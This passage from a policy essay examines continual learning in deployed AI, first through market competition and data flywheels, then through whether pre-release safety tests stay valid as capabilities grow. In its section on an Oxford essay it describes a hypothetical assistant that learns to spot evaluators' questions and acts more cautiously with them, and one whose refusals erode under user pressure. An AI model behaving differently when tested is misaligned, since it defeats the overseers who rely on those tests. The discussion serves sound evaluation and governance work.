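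There is little sign of lock-in among consumers either. Hale (2026) reported in *ChatGPT market share falls below 50% for first time* that ChatGPT's share crossed that mark in June 2026, while Gemini gained. The News in Data cites an estimate that Claude's mobile app grew from 9 million monthly users to 157 million in the year to August 2026. ChatGPT was still growing over this period, so many people may have added a second assistant instead of leaving the first. Even so, ChatGPT's memory of its users did not keep them from trying a competitor.

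### The gap between closed and open-weight models

Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, and its developer cannot see how it is used on other companies' servers. If progress depends on the developer's own deployment experience, open-weight models should therefore fall further and further behind closed ones.

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured how many days open-weight models lag behind closed ones. For each major open-weight model, Raschka counted the days from when a publicly available closed model first matched its score to when its weights became public. The scores come from Artificial Analysis's Progress Index, which puts models of different dates on one scale. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot released its weights on 4 November 2026. By 3 December the gap had grown to 93 days, only because 29 more days had passed. Amazon's Ergo,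 the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind.

The gap at release has shown no steady trend. It was 71 days for Meta's Llama 3.1 in 2024, 130 for DeepSeek-R1 in 2025 and 95 for Kimi K3 in July 2026. A September report from Mozilla put the best Chinese open-weight models four months behind, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. Results also depend on the test. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored above Claude Fable 5.1 on the October version of the Intelligence Index but level with it on Raschka's. Raschka notes that closed developers may have reached the same scores earlier with models they kept private.

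Moonshot managed this with "far, far fewer resources" than Anthropic and OpenAI, according to Interconnects' *Kimi K3*. Three days after presenting Kimi K3, Moonshot stopped accepting new subscriptions because demand had exceeded its computing capacity, as Krywko (2026) reported in *China's Kimi K3 and the rise of open-weight AI models*. A developer cannot learn from customers it has no chips to serve, so a shortage of chips would also slow a data flywheel. Releasing the weights lets other companies serve those customers, but those companies then own the session records.

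A developer with relatively little deployment experience can get within about three months of the leaders. The leaders' users may still have contributed to that progress, because followers may have trained on the leading models' answers. The gap measures how quickly rivals can match a result, whatever first produced it.

### Good data without a leading base model

Cursor is close to the opposite case, with excellent usage data but no frontier model of its own. It built both Composer 2 and Composer 2.5 from Moonshot's Kimi K2.5.

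*Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, compares Composer 2.5 with the leading models of spring 2026. On an independent index of coding agents, Composer scored 63, behind Claude Opus 4.7 at 67 and GPT-5.5 at 65, each running in its own developer's tool at a high setting. On CursorBench, Composer scored 63.2%, slightly below Claude and GPT at their highest settings (64.8% and 64.3%) but above them at their default settings (61.6% and 59.2%). An average task cost $0.44 with Composer and $4.14 with Claude at its highest setting.

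Cursor's knowledge of its users helped it make a cheap product that nearly matched the leaders at one kind of work, although much of the credit belongs to Moonshot's base model and to 25 times as many synthetic tasks as before. In April 2026, Cursor agreed to train its models on SpaceX's hardware, in the deal that led to its purchase by SpaceX, and it began training new models from scratch. The data flywheel was worth a great deal of money to Cursor's owners, but the company apparently also needed far more chips than it had.

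The financial information company Bloomberg had a different kind of good data, its own large collection of financial text, and trained a language model called BloombergGPT on it. An article from the Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative describes a 2026 talk in which the business professor Kartik Hosanagar used the model as a warning. BloombergGPT beat GPT-3 on financial tasks, but GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 overtook it within a year. OpenAI had already released both of those models when Bloomberg announced its own in March 2023. General models that used more computation could do better at finance without Bloomberg's archive.

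Hosanagar concludes that a one-off stock of proprietary data gives little protection and that a lasting advantage requires a live flywheel, in which users' actions keep improving the product. BloombergGPT supports only the first claim, because it learned from a static corpus and so couldn't test the second. Hosanagar also thinks the most powerful loop leaves people out, with the AI writing code, checking it automatically and learning from the result. But a newcomer with no customers could build that loop inside a laboratory, where the developer with the most chips and the best tests has the advantage.

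### Tesla and Waymo

Self-driving cars may provide the best natural test of whether having more deployment data puts a company ahead. Tesla's customers have driven billions of miles while supervising its driver-assistance software. Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company, has a much smaller fleet and concentrated on driving without anyone at the wheel. Waymo reached driverless service first, which suggests that the quantity of data was not decisive.

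Waymo reached it years earlier and was still well ahead in late 2026. The table's mileage figures come from *Musk declares Tesla Robotaxi win over Waymo* (Lambert, 2026) and *Tesla Robotaxi fleet hits one million* (James, 2026). Tesla's fleet size and December total come from *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles* (Kothari), and Waymo's service area comes from *4 Million Trips Per Month?* (The Last Driver License Holder, 2026).

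| | Waymo | Tesla |
|---|---|---|
| Driverless miles per week | 3.90 million (average, April to June 2026) | 558,000 (best week up to late October 2026) |
| Total miles | 271.3 million driverless by June 2026 | Over 1 million driverless by early September 2026; 10 million by December, possibly including supervised miles |
| Taxi fleet | No exact figure published | Over 1,300 vehicles |
| Service | 13 metropolitan areas | Mostly Texas and Florida |

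Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, said in October that the race had never been a real contest, after Tesla's taxis covered 438,000 driverless miles in Austin in one week. Waymo's figure for the city was 406,000, but Lambert points out that this was an average from the spring. Waymo drove more miles per week in each of Phoenix, Los Angeles and the San Francisco Bay Area than Tesla did across its whole network.

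However, Tesla is growing quickly from a small base. It had driven a total of 380,000 driverless miles by late July, and by October it could cover more than that in a week. This is consistent with the idea that data has little visible value until a car is reliable enough to drive alone, and a great deal afterwards. Tesla's supervised miles may still prove valuable, and the comparison could look different in two years.

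Waymo rejects the plan to turn driver assistance into full self-driving, calling it a "false summit", according to Lambert's *Waymo takes a shot at Tesla's self-driving* (2026). Waymo has an obvious interest in saying so, but the two approaches do produce different records. When a supervising driver takes over, the log is evidence that the person was worried, but nobody learns what the car would have done next, whereas the record of a driverless mile includes the whole outcome. Likewise, an accounting assistant would produce different evidence if a human checked every entry than if it filed the accounts alone.

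The two companies also differ in too many other ways for a clean test. Waymo uses laser sensors and detailed maps, while Tesla relies on cameras. Tesla chose to operate mainly in states with few restrictions, and miles driven do not measure safety. The comparison still rules out the simplest version of the flywheel, in which the company with the most miles wins.

### Who may train on what

A developer can use deployment experience only if its customers allow it. The main developers had similar terms in late 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google could train on consumers' chats unless the user changed a setting, but did not train on paying business customers' data without permission. Anthropic had moved closer to the other two that autumn, when it asked consumers to decide whether it could use their chats. It keeps chats for up to five years if the user agrees, compared with 30 days otherwise.

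A chatbot's user count therefore overstates its usable experience in the work that matters most to Patel's forecast. A freelancer who does her books in a personal account may be helping to train the next model, while several thousand firms that use the accounting assistant under business contracts would supply no training data unless they opted in. The businesses that hold the best data can bargain over it. Vipra and Korinek (2023), in *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models*, make a similar point about a hospital, which can use its own treatment records to adapt a model, whereas OpenAI would have to pay for such records if it wanted to offer health care itself.

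Patel's prediction about subsidies has already come true on a small scale. In 2025 OpenAI gave some software developers a daily allowance of free use if they let it train on their traffic. The discount suggests that OpenAI valued the data, but free use also attracts customers, so it's hard to know how much of the discount was payment for data. No leading developer has yet reserved its best model for clients who agree to share their data, which was Patel's other suggestion.

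Courts and regulators can also change who has access to data. Vipra and Korinek cite a 2023 order that barred Amazon from training its Alexa assistant on children's data it had obtained improperly. The search case against Google goes further by requiring a company to share data. US judge Amit Mehta ruled in 2024 that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in search. In September 2025 he ordered it to give qualified competitors parts of its search index and some records of how people use its results, though not its advertising data. He considered competition from AI chatbots when choosing remedies, and chatbot makers could be among the qualified competitors. Google appealed in January 2026 and asked to postpone the data sharing during the appeal.

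Allcott and colleagues estimate that making Google share its click data with competitors would hardly change its market share. A similar order for AI agents might matter more, but it would be much harder to carry out because agent logs are harder to anonymize than click records. The log of an agent doing a bakery's yearly accounts, for example, contains the bakery's suppliers, wages and debts. In Hagiu and Wright's model, a follower that expects free data also has less reason to compete for its own customers.

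### Economies of scale in training

Vipra and Korinek argued in 2023 that the cost of training was the main force concentrating the AI market in a few companies. A developer pays this cost once and can then serve each extra customer cheaply, so the company with the most customers has the lowest average cost. They recognised that conversations with users could also improve a chatbot, but judged such network effects "relatively minor".

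Economies of scale favour whoever can raise the most money, so a rich newcomer can buy its way in, but an advantage based on users' data would be harder to buy. The history of xAI, Musk's AI company, fits the pattern of a rich newcomer. Its Grok-2 model reached the top three within 17 months of the company's founding in March 2023, which Korinek and Vipra take as a sign that anyone willing to spend enough could enter. xAI was not short of data, because it had a close relationship with the social network X, but it had no established chatbot to learn from.

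Vipra and Korinek's first paper also predicted that the market for the most capable models would tend towards a natural monopoly, with intense competition only among weaker models. A year later, their revised paper described fierce competition at the top, with prices that barely covered the cost of running the models. OpenAI had cut the price of a given amount of output by 92% in less than 20 months. The market may still be moving slowly towards monopoly, since fewer companies can afford each new step in training computation. But Moonshot's position in late 2026 is hard to explain with a simple theory based on either scale or users.

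Anthropic's plans suggest a third source of advantage, AI that improves its successors. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the company's prospectus as a bet on such AI. Anthropic warns in the prospectus that it will lose to its rivals if it doesn't achieve this, and Mowshowitz puts its commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion. If Anthropic expected its customers' sessions to be the main source of progress, it would probably have written a different plan, although it would still have needed many of the same chips.

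### The limits of evidence from frozen models

Almost all of this evidence comes from models that stayed the same between releases. Their developers learned from use slowly, in batches, and often without the most valuable records, so a modest benefit from having more users might have gone unnoticed.

A rough calculation suggests not. Suppose usage data raises a model's algorithmic efficiency with a returns exponent of a, and that ChatGPT's 4.5 times as many users gave OpenAI 4.5 times as much data as Anthropic. OpenAI's models would then be 4.5^a times as efficient. Ho and colleagues estimate that efficiency improves about sixfold a year anyway, so the advantage would be worth

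12 × a × ln 4.5 ÷ ln 6 months

of ordinary progress. With a at 0.1, this is one month, and with a at 0.3 it is three. The leading developers release new models every few months, so a one-month advantage would disappear among differences in timing, talent and luck. The rankings make a value well above 0.3 hard to believe for the methods of 2023 to 2026, but they can't distinguish 0.1 from zero.

A better way of learning from use could raise *a*, but we can't estimate by how much from the old rankings. It could also weaken the forces that kept competitors close, since skills learned from rare cases are harder to copy than a training method.

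Other findings should carry over better. Companies will still be reluctant to share their ledgers, a developer will need chips to serve the customers it learns from, and old data will lose value when a better base model arrives. All three limit the leader's advantage, even if its model learns every day.

The prediction about lock-in is the least tested. A frozen model keeps nothing in its weights from a customer's sessions, so how easily customers could switch in 2026 is very weak evidence about models that do. A bakery that changes accounting assistants today can copy its file of notes into the new one. If the old assistant had stored three years of bookkeeping in its weights, the bakery would have to leave that behind, unless its contract or the law gave it a right to records that a competitor could use to train a replacement.

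## Whether tests before release stay valid when capability grows afterwards

A model that has stored three years of a bakery's bookkeeping in its weights differs from the model its developer tested. This would rarely be dangerous if the model only did bookkeeping, but the same model may also be used to look for software flaws at a security company and plan experiments at a drug maker. If the developer pools what the model learns from these customers, every user gets a model that can help more with breaking into computers and handling pathogens than the released version could. Developers and governments rely heavily on tests before release to limit such skills.

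### What the tests establish

A pre-deployment assessment supports a narrower claim than "this model is safe". The claim is that one checkpoint, with a certain amount of help from tools, prompts and computing power, stays below a danger threshold by some margin. The threshold might be the ability to break into a company's network without an expert's help. If s is the measured skill and T is the threshold on the same scale, the margin is

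m = T/s

When m is 2, the skill must double to reach the threshold. Real assessments combine many tests and rarely produce one number, so m is a simplification.

Developers need the margin because a model can become more capable after the tests. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) recommended treating test results as a lower bound and taking protective measures early. It cites Anthropic's policy of that year, which counted a dangerous task as passed if the model succeeded 10% of the time, and the threshold as reached if the model passed half the tasks.

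Several things can use up the margin:

| Source of gain | Changes the weights? | Could testers find it before release? |
|---|---|---|
| More computing power per task | No | Yes, if they pay for it |
| Better tools, prompts and surrounding software | No | Partly; outsiders may invent better ones later |
| Memory | No | Partly; it depends on what the model writes down for its users |
| Fine-tuning by a customer | Yes | Partly, by fine-tuning test versions |
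| Updates from use | Yes | No; the records do not exist yet |

Memory belongs on the list because repeated changes to what a model remembers can shift which requests it refuses, as *Context Scaling* (2026) warns.

*On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) separates elicitation, which makes a model more reliable at something it could already do, from creation, which extends what it can do at all. The last column depends on this distinction, because thorough testers can look for gains from elicitation in advance. Training on use could produce either kind of gain, and the name of the training method doesn't indicate which. Much of the gain in Cursor's Tab model looks like elicitation, since Tab mainly learned when not to show a suggestion. If most learning from deployment is like that, a careful test before release would remain informative for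 longer.

### Gains without retraining the base model

To compare very different techniques, Davidson and colleagues translated each improvement into training computation:

compute-equivalent gain = C′/C

C is the computation used to train the model, and C′ is the amount an unimproved model would need to reach the same score. On tests of facts and arithmetic, one model that had learned to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools beat a model trained with about 20 times as much computation. Teaching it to use the tools took about 0.1% of its original training computation. Most of the techniques surveyed improved performance by more than a fivefold increase in training computation would, and some by more than a 20-fold increase would. The fine-tuning usually took less than 1% of the original training computation.

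These figures are rough. The researchers took their data from other papers, most of the gains were narrow, and a high value can simply mean that extra training helps little on that benchmark. The models are also all long out of date.

More recent measurements come mainly from cybersecurity. In *More compute, more capability*, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) raised the limit on tokens per task from 2.5 million to 50 million, which lengthened the best models' 80% time horizon from about 2 hours to about 14. Under the lower limit, horizons had been doubling every 4.7 months as new models came out, so raising it added the equivalent of about 13 months of progress. An assessor who used the lower limit and measured danger by time horizon might have reported a fourfold safety margin when there was none.

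The extra tokens are cheap. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports an average cost of around $10 per attempt with a 50-million-token limit. About 8% of the tasks were solved only when the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. In simulated attacks on two networks, AISI found gains of up to 59% from a tenfold increase in tokens, with no sign of a plateau.

More computation doesn't help on every task. On HealthBench, a medical test, every model levelled off within its usual budget. AISI thinks extra tokens help most where an agent can check its own work. The method may also overstate what the models can do. According to *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), the technical paper behind these benchmark results, a model could submit up to 999 answers per attempt, but a real login page may lock the account after a few wrong passwords.

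Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, studied what an attacker could do with an openly available model and no outside help. With eight hours on one AI chip, they raised an agent's score on a set of hacking puzzles by more than 40% relative to its starting score. They tried repeated attempts, longer attempts, better prompts, a better workflow, and fine-tuning the model on its own successful solutions. The fine-tuning is a small version of learning from deployment, and it needed no users because correct answers to the puzzles can be verified without them. The puzzles came from a competition for high school students, so the result is stronger evidence about how little computing an attacker needs to improve an agent than about serious attacks.

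Assessors have to test a model together with the software around it, because testing the weights alone would miss some of these gains. In *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations*, Gai, Block and Risteski (2026) found that software that calls a small model many times did significantly better than models trained to imitate the software's results. They also proved, assuming a widely believed conjecture in complexity theory, that training can't transfer the whole advantage into a model of the same type.

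In *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model capability gains*, Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind and the Centre for the Governance of AI conclude that tests before release become less effective as more progress comes from outside the base model. They argue that even if the base model still sets the limit, as the use of leading models in most impressive systems suggests, cheap improvements let more people reach a dangerous level of capability with models that are already available. They suggest that testers estimate what someone with given resources could get a model to do in a given time, rather than the most it could ever do.

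### Small updates that each pass

Suppose a developer updates its model every five hours, as Cursor can with Composer, and each update raises a dangerous skill by 0.5%. Before each release, the developer compares the new version with the previous one and stops if the skill has risen by more than 2%. Every update passes. A 30-day month has 144 updates, so by the end of it the skill has multiplied by

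1.005¹⁴⁴ ≈ 2.05

The model has used up a margin of 2 without failing a test.

Making the test stricter would be very expensive. If the model succeeds at 20% of attempts at a dangerous task, a 0.5% improvement brings it to 20.1%. The number of attempts each version needs for the difference to equal two standard errors is

n = 4 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)]/(p₂ − p₁)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two success rates. That comes to about 1.3 million attempts, or $13 million per version at $10 each. Even a reliable 2% test would take about 80,000 attempts, every five hours. A rise from 20% to 40% shows up in about 40.

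The easier solution is to compare each version with the last one that had a full assessment. Small steps then add up to a difference that a modest test can detect. With a limit of 50% above that baseline, this developer would have to stop after 82 updates, or 17 days. *Thomson* (2026), which describes the continued training of an existing model, makes the general point that an evaluation must establish both the final level and what has changed since the starting checkpoint.

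The growth rate in this example is assumed, and it is probably high. The best-documented gain from Composer's live training was about 2% over a series of updates, in ordinary coding. At the assumed rate, steady compounding would also multiply the skill by about 6,000 in a year, which is implausible. In the earlier case, where a was 0.1 and b was 2, quality took until year 256 to double. With growth that slow, a margin of 1.5 after the first year would last almost another 25 years. Drift between tests is therefore a serious problem only if the usage loop is much stronger than in that case, or if a particular dangerous skill grows much faster than general quality.

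### How often to retest

If a skill doubles every d days, it uses up a margin of m after d × log₂ m days. The developer also needs r days to run the tests and act on them, so it has to start the next assessment within

d × log₂ m − r

days of the last one. The table sets r at seven.

| Margin left at the last test | Skill doubles every 29 days | Every 4.7 months | Every year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | Less than 1 day | 31 days | 89 days |
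| 1.5 | 10 days | 77 days | 207 days |
| 2 | 22 days | 136 days | 358 days |
| 4 | 51 days | 279 days | 723 days |

The first growth rate is the one in the example. The second is AISI's figure for cyber time horizons across successive releases. This is the closest available measurement, although those gains came from new models rather than updates to a single model.

Retesting doesn't restore the margin. With a margin of 2 and the fastest growth, the skill would be 69% higher by an assessment on day 22, and the remaining margin would cover only the seven days needed for testing and response. The developer would then have to stop updating, remove the skill or add safeguards that make a higher level acceptable.

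The formula also depends on a growth rate that nobody knows in advance. A cautious developer would use a high estimate, because if the skill grows twice as fast as expected, the margin lasts half as long. Users could deliberately corrupt shared learning, and a schedule based on ordinary growth would not allow for that.

### The argument that learning breaks evaluations

Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) argues that tests of a frozen model remain valid because users get the object that the testers saw. If the model learns during use, the test report describes a version that no longer exists. The essay imagines a coding assistant that passes its tests and then changes over six months in three ways:

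- It learns about exploiting software from security researchers who discuss vulnerabilities for legitimate reasons.
- It finds that people who object to a refusal usually have a good reason, so it refuses less often.
- It learns to recognise the formal, systematic questions that testers ask, and behaves more cautiously with them than with ordinary users.

None of these requires an attacker. The second is the most plausible on present evidence, because OpenAI's GPT-4o update, which made the model flatter users, showed that training on users' approval can weaken other goals. The essay adds that the same weights hold a model's skills and its safety training, so a model can lose its tendency to refuse harmful requests in the same way it can forget how to handle construction accounts.

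According to the essay, a harmful lesson is much harder to remove from a model's weights than from its memory, where a developer can delete the harmful document. The developer can reliably undo changes to the weights by returning to an earlier checkpoint, but the model then loses everything it has learned since. The essay's claim that everything depends on a frozen model seems too strong for 2026, since AISI's results show that a test can give misleading results even for a model whose weights never change.

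Continuous testing creates another problem, because the model might learn from the tests how to pass them. The developer could keep test sessions out of the training data. Developers that sign the European Union's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) already commit not to train on outside evaluators' tests without permission. Even if no version trains on the tests, using them to decide which of 144 versions a month reach the public would partly select for versions that suit those tests. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026) therefore recommends evaluating a new version independently of the scores that selected it, with the memory and tools it will have in use.

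The Oxford essay suggests limits on how far a model may drift from its tested state, logs of what the model has learned, separate parts for stable safety behaviour and for new learning, and continuous certification. It also expresses hope that researchers will be able to check directly whether the internal mechanisms behind refusals survive each update. By its own account, none of these methods is fully developed.

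### When every user has a different model

Wilf-Townsend's analysis in the legal publication Lawfare deals mostly with what happens when customers' own versions of a model diverge. There could eventually be at least as many models as users. The EU's AI Act and California's SB 53 apply some of their rules only to models trained with more than a certain amount of computation. Wilf-Townsend argues that training computation becomes a worse guide to capability if a model can gain dangerous skills after release, for example at a drug company or a university laboratory.

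Liability would also become harder to assign. In one of Wilf-Townsend's examples, a developer trains a model not to discriminate by race, a software company adapts it for insurers, and an insurance agent's everyday use gradually makes it discriminate again. The agent caused this without intending to and has little ability to detect it. The developer has the expertise but no longer has full control. Rules aimed at companies instead of models have a similar weakness, because they also focus on what a developer does before release.

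These difficulties are much greater for within-user than for across-user learning. A shared model may change every day, but testers have only one model to test. If 5,000 accounting firms each had private weights, testing each version once on 78 cyber tasks would cost about $3.9 million at AISI's average price. A regulator could ask for fewer tests on versions that learn only from ledgers and more on those that learn from security work, but somebody would have to know what each version was learning. Wilf-Townsend points out that monitoring individual customers' models would raise serious privacy concerns. The alternative is to regulate how developers let their models change, which might protect privacy better but restrict useful learning.

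### Patel's monthly or quarterly inspections

Because of the same problem, Patel concludes that governments should not settle on a system of safety regulation now. If a model changes every day, the moment between training and release is no longer especially important, and laws built around that moment could lock in an outdated approach. If governments want safety evaluations at all, Patel would prefer monthly or quarterly inspections of developers.

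How often inspections are needed depends on how fast a dangerous skill grows. If the skill doubles every 4.7 months and a response takes a week, quarterly inspections are frequent enough when each finds a margin of at least 1.6, and monthly inspections when each finds at least 1.2. If the skill doubles every 29 days, the required margins are about 10 for quarterly inspections and 2.4 for monthly ones, so quarterly inspections would be too rare for almost any realistic margin.

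Regular inspections also work better for gradual change than for sudden change. Composer's largest documented advances came from new rounds of training before release, not from the live loop. If developers keep releasing much stronger base models a few times a year, a new one could be in public use for up to three months before its first scheduled inspection. A rule could require a full assessment of each new base model and regular inspections in between. Patel's uncertainty about future technology is a good reason to let regulators revise the rules, but it doesn't show that having no rules in the meantime would be safer.

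### Testing and reversing updates in batches

A developer can train a model on usage data between releases, test each new checkpoint, and release it only if it passes, as Cursor does with Composer. Each user then works with a fixed, tested version, even if that version lasts only five hours. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) recommends building the tests from past failures, trying each update on a small share of traffic, and setting criteria for automatic rollback.

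This is a strong reply to the claim that evaluation becomes impossible, but it works only if the tests measure the right things. The checks that Jackson and colleagues describe are meant to catch a model that has become worse, so a model that has become better at breaking into computers would pass them. Five hours is also too short for assessments that rely on human experts. A developer could run quick automated tests on every update and a full assessment whenever the total change since the last full assessment reached a limit. Rollback helps only after somebody has noticed a problem, and it cannot undo an attack that has already happened.

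*Towards Safe World Models* (2026), which concerns AI for robots and similar systems, adds that one successful update is not evidence of lasting safety, and that a shared checkpoint can cause the same failure at many sites at once. Good records would help developers find the cause of such failures. *Context Scaling* recommends that developers trace each harmful decision to the memory, tool, document or model update behind it, and be able to reverse memory and weights separately. These measures would also help with Wilf-Townsend's insurance case.

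*Towards trustworthy agentic AI* acknowledges that strict gates of this kind delay useful improvements and suggests applying them mainly to tools that can do the most damage. *When Validation Stops Learning* (2026) points out that a gate rejecting every update will have a perfect safety record while the model learns nothing, so developers should also count the useful updates they reject.

Some researchers doubt that freezing a model is the safe choice. *Deployed Reinforcement Learning should be Continual* (2026) argues that a fixed system gets worse as the world changes around it, or needs people to intervene, and that both carry risks. For example, a fixed accounting assistant might still apply last year's tax rules. The argument is good for errors of this kind but weaker for dangerous skills, because a model can keep up with tax law without learning how to attack computers.

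### Rules for models that change

The EU's AI Act has an explicit rule for systems that keep learning. Providers of high-risk systems, which include some biometric systems and medical devices, must show that a system meets the Act's requirements, and must show it again after a "substantial modification". The original text on the European Commission's *Article 43* page doesn't count changes from continued learning as substantial if the provider determined them in advance and included them in the documentation. The European Commission's *Recital 128* adds that the first assessment must have covered them. A 2026 amending law, shown in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), has changed Article 43, so the current wording may differ. Hogan Lovells' *Conformity assessment of continuously learning AI-based medical devices in the EU* finds it unclear how the exemption fits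 with the separate EU rules on medical devices.

American medical regulation uses a similar idea. A manufacturer can submit a predetermined change control plan, which describes planned changes to its software, how it will test them and what their effects should be. If the Food and Drug Administration approves the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without applying again. In 2023, the agency and the Canadian and British regulators published guiding principles for these plans, which *Provably Safe Model Updates* (2025) cites.

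Such a plan suits a program that reads X-rays, because the manufacturer can specify that the program will retrain on images from new scanners and must stay above a certain accuracy. It suits a general model less well, because nobody can list in advance what the model will learn from several thousand companies. A developer could instead commit to limits on the outcome, such as no dangerous skill rising more than 50% above its assessed level. The plan would then work like the drift limit in the Oxford essay.

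For the most capable general models, the EU's Code of Practice is more relevant than the exemption in Article 43. Developers who choose to sign it agree to leave a safety margin that allows for "capability improvements after the time of assessment", and to run lighter tests at trigger points, which they may define by time, computation or user access. They must update a model's safety report if further training, new tools or more computing power materially changes its capabilities. If a deliberate change to the model triggers the update, they must finish a full assessment before releasing that change. They must also update the reports for their most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions.

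These rules don't fit a five-hour update cycle well. A developer could argue that no single 0.5% improvement is material, although the total after several weeks would clearly be. If the only fixed deadline were the six-monthly report, the skill in the example could grow about 80-fold between reports. The Code offers a way to prevent this because it requires developers to state the conditions under which their safety case would no longer hold. One condition could be a set amount of change since the last full assessment, however many updates it took.

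Developers also have their own policies, called frontier safety frameworks, which describe the tests and safeguards they plan to use as their models improve. The International AI Safety Report's *Second Key Update* (2025) counted at least 12 companies with such frameworks, more than twice as many as a year earlier. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one company as saying it may test more often, or lower the score that raises an alarm, if "the rate of progress suggests our safety buffer is no longer adequate". This is the right trigger in principle because it depends on both the margin and the growth rate. But the company only says that it "may" act, and the reviewers wanted more detail on how it ensures the buffer is wide enough.
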